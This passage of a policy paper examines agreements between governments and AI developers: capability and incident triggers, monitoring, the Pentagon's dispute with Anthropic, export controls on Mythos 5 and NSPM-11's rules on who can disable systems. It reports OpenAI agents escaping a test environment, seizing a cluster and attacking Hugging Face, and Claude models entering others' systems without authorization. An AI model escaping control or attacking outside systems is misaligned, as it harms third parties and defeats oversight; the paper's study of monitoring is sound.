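In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13. OpenAI discovered only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

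The most useful trigger would have been one that automatically paused the agents when they left the test environment. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Under the 30-minute rule for pausing, staff could have stopped the agents more than a day before the break-in.

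That test favors OpenAI, because the company already knew what had happened when it improved the system. A September incident is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet because of a configuration mistake. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, so people knew about the access while the training run was under way, though only after it had happened.

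A pause rule alone would have achieved little in July. OpenAI was not monitoring every training run and internal use in which models had tools, so there might have been no alert to act on. An incident trigger depends on the company's ability to notice incidents. It can also favor careless companies, since a developer that monitors its models poorly will report fewer problems and may stay in a looser tier. An agreement should therefore set a minimum level of monitoring before it attaches any consequences to incidents.

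A reporting trigger would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's Senate Bill 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act, introduced the same month, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal use. If the 72 hours ran from discovery, OpenAI would have had until July 23 to report the incident, ten days after the attack ended.

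A report at that point could still have helped other companies. Anthropic and UK AISI later disclosed similar but less serious incidents. A trigger requiring every frontier developer to check its own test environments might have uncovered some of these problems sooner.

The final question is who decides when work can resume. OpenAI decided on its own to pause some training for two weeks, hold its largest planned run for longer, and restart that run on August 28. An agreed trigger might have required CAISI or another outside body to confirm the new protections first. That could have made the restart more credible, but a slow or understaffed agency could also have extended a pause of a few weeks to several months.

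### Lead times

A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles about once during a 120-day government task, such as the one NSPM-11 set for security partnerships, and grows 64-fold in two years. Work on a protection that takes two years to build must therefore start when capability is at one sixty-fourth of the level that requires it.

A doubling time of four months is plausible but not settled. Egan and colleagues note that the length of software tasks AI could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between a January 2025 executive order and the AI Action Plan it commissioned. Doubling every four months would give a 2.8-fold increase over that period. The Institute for Progress uses a doubling time of roughly seven months for software tasks and five months for cyber capabilities.

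| Time needed | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | 5 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 5.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 28-fold | 11-fold |

Even on the slowest assumption, officials would have to start a two-year project when models are at about a tenth of the dangerous level. If the length of tasks models can do doubles every four months, work on a protection needed at 64-hour tasks would have to begin when models can do one-hour tasks. At that rate, work that began only when models reached METR's 16-hour limit would finish when they could do tasks of 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work for one person.

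Task length is only a proxy for danger, so a model that can work twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The danger might jump when a model masters the one step of an attack that earlier models could not complete, or hardly change if the model only gets better at writing ordinary software. It also depends on how well the likely targets defend themselves. The arithmetic is useful for deciding how early to start, but not for determining what level is dangerous.

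An agreement can allow for lead times by setting two thresholds for each danger. The lower one starts preparation, such as designing a secure facility or clearing staff, and the higher one triggers limits on the model. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly applies safeguards before a model reaches one of its critical levels, and in April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Even a low threshold would probably come too late for the slowest projects, such as SL5 security, which may take five years or more. A government that wants those protections should start work on a fixed date instead of waiting for a threshold.

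### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite set out the best-known theory of stepwise government control in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), where they argued for combining persuasion with sanctions. They pictured the regulator's options as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, officials explain the rules and appeal to a company's sense of responsibility. If that fails, they might send a warning, then impose a fine and finally take away a license. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the pyramid as a ladder of sanctions with coercion as the last resort.

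The theory depends on movement both up and down the tiers. Valerie Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007) explains that most taxpayers will respond to persuasion from an authority they consider legitimate, partly because they know it has stronger powers. Officials use those powers when they need to and return to persuasion once a taxpayer cooperates.

Officials climb this pyramid when a company breaks the rules. The tiers resemble it, but a company that has followed every rule can still move to a deeper tier because its model has become more capable. *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020), a post on a regulation blog, makes the general point that not every system of escalation is responsive regulation.

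If a deeper tier looks like a punishment, developers have a reason to hide what their models can do. Cooperation can't return a company to a lower tier, as it does in the pyramid, because cooperating doesn't make the company's model less capable. Starting with persuasion works best when the first violation is minor and the regulator gets another chance, so it is a poor approach to an error that releases a dangerous model's weights.

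Governments could still use the pyramid within each tier. If a company with an ordinary model hid an incident, it might receive a warning and then an audit, but stay in the same tier. A company with a very capable model and a perfect record might move to a deeper tier and receive government help, with no sanctions. The pyramid would need some credible power at the top, which CAISI's voluntary agreements lack.

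### Readiness to move

A trigger is of little use if the government then has to work out what it is allowed to do. Egan and colleagues saw this gap in the AI Action Plan, which improved the flow of information but had no mechanism for changing policy quickly when a model crossed a critical threshold. Ordinary federal rulemaking can take two or three years. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years and 512-fold in three.

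Their main remedy is a set of policy playbooks. For each danger, a playbook would list the government's legal powers and show how to get the problem to the right decision-maker. A working group led by two White House offices would keep the playbooks current, since both plans and powers can go out of date. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan went eight years without a substantial revision, and the main powers in the Defense Production Act had expired by November 2025.

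The government can sometimes act much faster. Congress negotiated and passed the CARES Act, a large pandemic relief law, in just over a week in March 2020. In 2024, CISA told civilian agencies to disconnect a vulnerable piece of network software within two days. But CISA's directives do not bind private companies, and the emergency law that presidents use most often applies only to threats that come at least substantially from abroad. That law might suit a case of foreign theft, but it would be a poor fit for a case in which an American company's own AI agents had escaped.

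Egan and colleagues propose that reporting and testing stay voluntary for now, while officials prepare a plan to make both mandatory if companies stop cooperating. They also propose quarterly reports to Congress, triggers for more detailed reports, and joint exercises with companies. The exercises may take the least effort of these measures. An afternoon spent working through a hypothetical AI escape would show whether anyone knew who could order a pause.

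The Institute for Progress focuses on what companies should do after a threshold is crossed. It wants CAISI to write guidelines in advance, including if-then commitments, required levels of human oversight, and plans for moving staff and computing power from automated AI research to safety work or useful applications. Officials and companies would start considering such a move once a threshold is crossed, but the Institute does not ask them to commit to it now. This makes agreement easier, but it means they must make the hardest decision, whether to move those resources, during an emergency.

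CAISI would also need more people to run such a system. The Institute recommends 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, more than eight times CAISI's reported budget. The Institute would also let CAISI place staff inside companies and give it a direct line to a senior official. That line could shorten the time between a tester's finding and a decision, which is the most uncertain part of a trigger.

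### Rules for stepping down

Models seldom become less capable, so a rule that relaxes controls only when a test score falls may never relax them. Changes in circumstances can still reduce the danger, and each kind of trigger requires different evidence.

| Reason for stepping up | Evidence for stepping down |
|---|---|
| Measured capability | Defenders have fixed the main weaknesses, or equally capable models are widely available |
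| An incident | The company has fixed the cause and an outsider has confirmed it |
| Foreign theft | The campaign has ended, or the targeted model is out of date |
| Automation of AI research | Progress has slowed for several months, or oversight has caught up |

Every move to a higher tier should have an end date, and officials should have to give new reasons to extend it. CISA's directives must use the least intrusive means for the shortest practicable period, which is a useful standard. Ending a move early can make a large difference, as the expected-loss example showed.

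Officials could base the length of some limits on how far competitors trail. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese and open models are about eight months behind the frontier. If that is right, people could get the same capability elsewhere for about the last 16 months of a two-year limit on releasing an American model. Officials could instead set the limit at eight months and use that time to help hospitals and banks fix their systems.

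OpenAI's clause about rivals is a stepping-down rule of this kind, with sensible conditions. The company must confirm that a rival has released a comparable model without comparable safeguards, conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Even so, if every developer adopted the clause, the least careful one could lower the standards of all the others. A government agreement could reduce this risk by setting minimum safeguards that apply whatever competitors do.

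Measures that can fall as well as rise, such as the share of research that AI does, need a lower threshold for moving down a tier than for moving up. If a company moves up at 60 percent and the figure varies by three points from month to month, a single threshold could move it back and forth between tiers all year. Moving the company down only after two months in a row below 50 percent would prevent that.

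Officials can also end a tier's duties one at a time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its paused work piece by piece and let some resume under new controls while the rest stayed paused. A government could likewise end a limit on customers while still helping protect the weights. When a tier ends, officials should delete their copies of the model and give up their access to the company's network. They should keep the secure channel open and the company staff's security clearances active, since restoring these could take months if the danger returned.

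## Why agreed terms are hard to keep and hard to change

Governments and companies can agree on good triggers and still fail to honor them. No agreement covers every future case, especially for a product that changes every few months, so the two sides will eventually face a situation neither foresaw. The government then has an advantage, because it can change the law, issue a new order or buy from someone else after the company has disclosed internal information, and the company cannot take that information back. Economists call this a commitment problem. Officials may be sincere when they make a promise and still have good reasons to break it two years later. A company that expects this will share little.

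A developer may refuse to share information even if it thinks officials probably won't use it against the company. As an invented example, suppose government help with security is worth 2 to a developer, in arbitrary units, and the developer loses 10 if officials use its disclosures against it. If the chance of such use is *p*, sharing is worth 2 − 10*p* on average, so the developer shares only if it thinks *p* is below 0.2.

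Officials can raise that limit to 0.4 by doubling the value of the help or by halving the penalty, for example with a safe harbor. Lowering *p* is harder because it depends partly on people who have not taken office yet. Suppose the chance that the current officials would use the disclosures is only 0.05. There is a 40 percent chance that others will replace them while the information is still sensitive, and the developer thinks the chance that these successors would use it is 0.5. Then *p* is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.23. This is above the original limit, so the developer keeps quiet even though it trusts the current officials, and the government never gets the information. The government could therefore gain by limiting its own future powers, if it had a credible way to do so.

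Officials have the same problem with companies, because an agency that builds its work around one company's model needs that company to keep supplying it on the same terms. Suppose the model gives the agency 2 units of benefit, and losing it in the middle of an operation would do 10 units of harm. The agency should not rely on the model once the chance of losing it this way exceeds 0.2. Fear of such a loss was central to the Defense Department's case against Anthropic.

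### The Defense Department and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. Anthropic later supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

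In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a purchasing rule by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every departmental contract for AI services. By then, Anthropic had spent 18 months in vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance.

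Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

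The department's main reason was that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on February 24 that its concerns were understandable but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the company had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He later said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits.

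That phone call is the best argument on the department's side. A commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission, however reasonable the supplier intends to be. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes the general point that a vendor creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic replied that it had never tried to limit its technology on an ad hoc basis. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei had already confirmed that the company did not object to that use.

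At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense.

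### Two statutes and two rulings

The formal designations, dated March 3, used two different laws. Anthropic challenged each of them in a separate court.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A power over sensitive military systems, based on a 2010 measure | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Disputed wording | An "adversary" may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | The risk includes efforts to "otherwise manipulate" a system |
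| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not fit the definition in section 3252. Much of her reasoning was about motive. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, the day after the formal determination, he sent Amodei new contract language, writing that the two sides were "very close". In April, senior White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos with Anthropic.

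The government also backed away from its most alarming claim. Anthropic showed that it cannot see, change or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the department's systems, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The government still worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a new model before delivering it. The department and its cloud providers test each model before use, and Lin noted that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a hidden change.

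In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the majority found the department had "ample support" for its decision. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized and necessary, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

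The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they interpret different statutes, and the appeals court said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the other one. The appeals court read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic's good intentions did not matter. The statute Lin applied uses "subvert", which a company can hardly do in good faith. The judges did disagree about procedure. The majority thought that giving Anthropic a hearing first would not have changed the result, while Lin found that procedural errors the department had conceded were not harmless. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

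The majority's reading could reach many other companies, because almost every software supplier arranges or controls how its product works. Anthropic made this argument on October 13, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It claimed that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

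For now the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in department work. The September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. But a contractor that has built Claude into a military product faces legal risk whatever happened in California, because the government "only had to win once", as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

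The department's stated objection has also grown. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prevent the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The limits he described are broader than the two restrictions in the court record, which Anthropic says were the only ones it insisted on keeping.

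### What the dispute teaches other developers

A developer that follows this case could reasonably raise its estimate of *p*. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's statements in the negotiations as evidence against it, including its offer to grant exceptions by telephone, which the company might have considered a concession. The appeals court relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Courts have to use the evidence they are given, and a model's refusals are relevant to whether soldiers can depend on it. But a company that had been vaguer about its model's limits would have created less evidence against itself.

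The penalty was also much larger than the loss of a contract. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company feared it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full measures stood. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings. Anthropic survived well enough to go public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, but a smaller developer might not have survived.

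Other companies were still willing to work with the department after the break. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. The department was probably less inclined to compromise because it could turn to rivals, and one company's refusal protects the public only if its competitors refuse too.

An exit clause might have prevented much of the damage. It could have guaranteed six months of continued service, technical help with the move, and no consequences for Anthropic's other customers. Nobody disputed the department's right to buy from someone else, and Anthropic's lawyer argued at the appeals court that the government could simply stop buying a model that did not meet its needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The department might still have objected to the clause, since it wanted Claude without the restrictions rather than a smooth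 replacement. But the clause would have made it harder to justify the label as the only available precaution.

### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The second dispute concerned export controls rather than a contract. It began on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used those controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune reported that the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

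Export controls suited the government's purpose because they let officials act within hours, without a new law and without first proving their case in court. They can also cover access by a foreign national, so an order could apply to a product that people use through a website. But nationality was a poor measure of the danger. If the models' safeguards had a weakness, an American criminal could exploit it as easily as a foreign one. The order also kept some of Anthropic's own engineers away from models they might have helped to fix.

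There is little public evidence for the order. Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, bases its entry on Anthropic's announcement, which it marks as an unofficial source. Anthropic linked the order to national security but said that officials had given it no specifics, and it considered the weakness narrow. The report that Amazon's cloud division had warned officials about a way around the safeguards would explain the timing, but it doesn't establish how serious the problem was.

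Officials may have had good reasons for saying so little. A detailed account of how to get around a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to try it. If the model could find serious flaws in software, waiting a week for a full technical report might also have been reckless. These reasons justify keeping the evidence from the public for a while, but they are weaker grounds for keeping it from the developer, which has to repair the safeguards.

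On June 30 the Commerce Department terminated the directive, 18 days after it took effect. The department ended the order instead of licensing particular customers, so Anthropic no longer needed permission under it to restore access. The termination alone does not show what persuaded officials, or whether Anthropic promised them anything in return. Without published conditions, another developer cannot learn from the case what repair or test would be enough to get a model back on sale.

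Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). In a future emergency, such a process might let officials suspend a model for five days based on a sworn summary of the evidence, but require them to show the full evidence to a company employee with security clearance and get a judge's approval for any extension. The government could still act quickly, while the developer would know what it had to answer.

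The order also affected other companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. Thirteen days into the restriction, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, but it had just seen how quickly a competitor could lose its newest products.

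The directive did not break the terms of Executive Order 14409, which had not changed the export rules. But for a company deciding whether to cooperate, a promise about one power offers little protection if another agency can produce the same result with a different power. An agreement therefore needs to name both the legal tools and the outcomes it rules out, such as an unexplained suspension.

### NSPM-11 on ending contracts

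NSPM-11, which the White House issued a week before the June directive, turned part of the Defense Department's position into general policy. It directs the heads of national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also applies to subcontractors.

Agencies can end these contracts in two ways. Termination for default treats the company as having failed to perform, and the company may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. Termination for convenience requires no fault, and the government generally pays for work already done. Both are much milder than a supply chain designation because neither bars contractors from using the company's products elsewhere. The rule is therefore close to what Anthropic's lawyer said the government should have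 done.

A company can lose its contract for behavior that the contract permits, because the memorandum's test is whether the company's "conduct" violates the administration's policies rather than the agreed terms. Those policies range from faster adoption of AI to civil liberties, and most are instructions to agencies, so it is hard to tell what would count as a violation by a company. The memorandum requires a repeated pattern, which should protect a company from losing its contracts over one disagreement. But it does not define a pattern, give the company a right to reply or describe how the company can return to good standing.

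A law firm writing on the legal site Mondaq reads the rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is plausible three months after the break with Anthropic, though the rule's text does not mention usage limits. Ordinary rules for excluding a contractor from government business provide for notice and a chance to respond. Agencies could use those procedures for NSPM-11 without changing its policies.

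Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to one year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing, threat intelligence or other critical uses. They must report each exception in writing to two senior White House advisers within 30 days and cannot delegate the report. The exceptions are sensible because an agency that has to stop using a model may still need its developer's warnings about attacks. But a year may be too short to replace a supplier. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. At that pace, an agency that began vetting an uncleared replacement on the day it granted an exception would still have six months of vetting left when the exception expired. The memorandum does not specify whether an agency can renew an exception.

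### Who can switch a system off

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company has the "capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on. Agencies must also make sure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

The government's reason is that soldiers who plan an operation around a tool need to know it will work when the operation starts. The memorandum refers to a supply chain that nobody can sever during a conflict. Even a trustworthy company might go bankrupt, lose a lawsuit or fall under hackers' control. Its promises about what it will do offer no protection in these cases, but a rule about what it can do covers them all.

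How hard the rule is to meet depends on where the model runs. A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers, so an agency would need a copy that runs on machines the government controls. Claude Gov seems to have met this requirement already, judging by Lin's findings. The agency can also manage updates if it tests each new version and keeps the old one until it is satisfied with the new one.

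Refusals that a company trains into a model are a harder case. A model that refuses to choose a target prevents a use, even though the company can no longer alter the model. If agencies adopt the appeals court's view of manipulation, they could treat ordinary safety training as a forbidden capability. They would then have to specify which refusals they accept, since even the military does not want a model that will help anyone with anything.

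Critics worry that the rule could also remove a safeguard. Suppose a developer learns that a model it has delivered tends to attack other computers when it meets an obstacle, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Under NSPM-11, the developer can warn the agency but cannot stop the model. The memorandum calls for systems to be controllable, which includes being able to take corrective action, but it leaves that action to the government. This can work if the agency has staff who can judge the warning quickly. A contract could require the agency to pause the model within an hour of such a warning unless a named commander decides, in writing, that the operation needs it. The commander would still make the final decision, and the company would have a record that it gave the warning.

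### Orders, laws, budgets and clearances

Partners can also lose an agreement without any dispute. About 20 months after President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, NSPM-11 rescinded it and the guidance that agencies had based on it. Agencies had 90 days to write a new policy on AI in national security systems. During that time, a company that had organized its work around the old guidance could not know what would replace it. A future president can rescind NSPM-11 in the same way.

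The usual way to protect the most important promises is to put them in a statute. Congress tried this for cyber threats with the 2015 information-sharing law, whose protections lasted through three presidencies before they began to lapse and be revived. Signed agreements are a partial substitute. CAISI's first two agreements outlasted the change of administration in 2025, whereas Biden's executive order on AI did not. Agreements may last longer than executive orders because the other party can object if a new government wants to drop them, and because both sides benefit.

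A president also cannot create legal powers by memorandum. NSPM-11 applies only as far as existing law allows and gives nobody a right to enforce it. When officials need a power that Congress has not granted, they look for one it granted for another purpose. In 2026 they applied a law on supply chain sabotage to a dispute over contract terms, and export controls to a suspected weakness in a model's safeguards. Using laws this way makes government conduct hard to predict, even when officials act in good faith.

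To remedy this, several people have proposed a law that would define when the government can restrict a model and how a company can appeal. Congress has not passed one. The European Union has, but the Commission could not enforce its rules until August 2026, so there is little experience to learn from so far. If the law let an agency update the definition of a frontier model, as Winter and Bullock suggest, companies would again depend on officials' restraint.

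A lack of money can prevent an agency from keeping an agreement it intends to keep. An agency that promises to evaluate a model within ten days and then loses two of its four evaluators will miss the deadline. NSPM-11 makes all of its tasks subject to available funds, so even a presidential instruction may not be carried out if Congress does not fund it. The memorandum directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and to start a reserve of outside experts. The analysis on Mondaq points out that it does not explain how the reserve would work, or whether companies that want defense contracts would be pressured to lend their staff. Britain has tried the more direct remedy of giving its institute a larger budget, which the United States has not done for CAISI on anything like the same scale.

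Clearances slow down changes of partner as well as changes of tier. If Anthropic's 18 months is typical, and capability doubles every four months, models will be about 23 times as capable at the end of the process as at the start. A government that quarrels with one cleared developer therefore cannot quickly bring in an uncleared one. The proposed remedy is to vet people and buildings before their clearances are needed, and to let one agency accept another's checks. Governments already vet defense contractors in advance. They have vetted frontier developers one at a time, usually after the company has decided to seek classified work.

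### Mutual dependence

Dependence gives both sides a reason to behave well, since each can hurt the other by leaving. It did not prevent the break between Anthropic and the Defense Department in 2026, but it slowed their separation. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks had collapsed. In early March, the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended on September 1. On September 11, the department was still preparing to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic's products by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

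The department is responding by using several suppliers. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gives agencies 120 days to make it easier to adopt advanced models from more than one company. In May, eight companies signed agreements for the department's classified networks. Having several suppliers protects the department well if one fails or withdraws.

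But having several suppliers also weakens each company's ability to hold the government to its terms. A threat to leave is serious when it comes from the only supplier, but when there are eight, the government can replace any that objects, and a company that knows this may not object at all. If all eight accept "any lawful use", the only remaining limits on an agency are the law and its own judgment.

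A government with several suppliers still depends on each developer for early testing and threat reports, because only the developer has its unreleased model. This is why Anthropic's position recovered somewhat in April. Weeks after the designation, federal agencies wanted access to Mythos, and Anthropic offered substantial help with securing critical software at no charge to national security customers. A developer's bargaining power in the upper tiers may therefore depend more on how far its newest model is ahead of others than on its contracts.

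### The ratchet

Controls that officials impose in a crisis often stay after it ends. This tendency, known as a ratchet, does not require bad intentions. Suppose that lifting a restriction would save companies and their customers 5 units, but with a 2 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 2, so lifting the restriction would bring a net benefit of 3 on average. But the official who decides might get credit for only a tenth of the saving, or 0.5, and half of the blame for any harm, or 1 on average. The official therefore keeps the restriction, even though the public would be better off without it.

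In the two disputes of 2026, the restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended after 18 days, while the Defense Department's label was still in force in late November, more than eight months after Hegseth applied it. The difference may be partly due to who was affected. The June order deprived customers around the world of two popular products at once, so many people had a reason to complain. The label mainly affected one company and its partners, and rivals were ready to take the work.

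Even in the June case, the government only partly loosened its control. The formal order ended, but by mid-July the administration was reportedly still deciding, informally, which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. An informal control is harder to remove than a formal one because there is no text to repeal and no date on which anyone must defend it.

The proposed remedy is to set an end date for every restriction, as in the stepping-down rules. American policy has done this only in places, and it often lets protections for companies expire while restrictions on them continue. NSPM-11 requires a yearly review of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but its exceptions for companies expire within a year, while the rule that ends their contracts has no expiry date. The section 3252 designation was permanent from the day Anthropic received it, with 30 days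 to appeal. By contrast, the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats has repeatedly expired or come close to expiring. A government that wanted more cooperation could instead make restrictions lapse after 90 days unless an official renews them, and offer a safe harbor that lasts ten years.

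## Who checks the companies and the agencies

Most of what the public knows about the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic comes from lawsuits. When a company and an agency get along, nobody sues, and their dealings leave few public records. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised Executive Order 14409 when President Trump signed it. Their praise suggests that the order suits them, but is weak evidence that it protects everyone else.

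### How contented partners can fail the public

R Street's main worry is capture, which can happen without corruption. Officials who learn about AI mostly from the companies can start to judge proposals by how much trouble they would cause those companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, may be an example. In July 2025 the AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its earlier cases and orders for any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC later set aside its order against Rytr, which offers an AI writing tool, as DiResta explains in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*.

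However, Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, had opposed the Rytr order from the start. The tool could generate fake consumer reviews, but he argued that a developer should not be held responsible for what customers might do with a general-purpose product, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. The reversal may simply reflect his legal views. The government's treatment of Anthropic is also evidence against simple regulatory capture, since a captured government would probably not have forced Fable 5 off the market.

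Poor decisions made in secret can persist because few people outside the partnership can notice them. On the day of the White House Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The public learned this from journalists, and it is unclear whether any of the officials who worked with OpenAI already knew. Companies sometimes disclose embarrassing incidents themselves. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But a company that discloses voluntarily also chooses when to do so, as the Medicare case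 showed.

Close cooperation can also protect a few firms from competition, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose audits, secure facilities and safety staff cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion and 20 percent for one with $100 million. In September 2026 Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. So far this is an argument about incentives, and a record of small developers closing or selling out because of safety rules would be much better evidence.

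Finally, officials can gain private influence over powerful systems. An official who can delay a launch can ask for an unrelated favor by telephone and leave no record. The administration's decisions in mid-2026 about who could use new models show how much officials can do informally. Formal powers can also give officials this kind of influence. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat a company as deceiving consumers if it distorts a model's answers for undisclosed purposes. To apply that policy, officials would have to decide whether a model's answers, including those about politics, are distorted.

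The same episode is also some evidence of the FTC's independence. A presidential order had told the commission to explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI output, but according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), it made no meaningful argument that federal law does so. The danger would be greater in a government-run project with a very powerful model. Hastings-Woodhouse wants such a project to plan its response to an "internal power grab", just as it would for the theft of its model.

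### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It has four layers of control:

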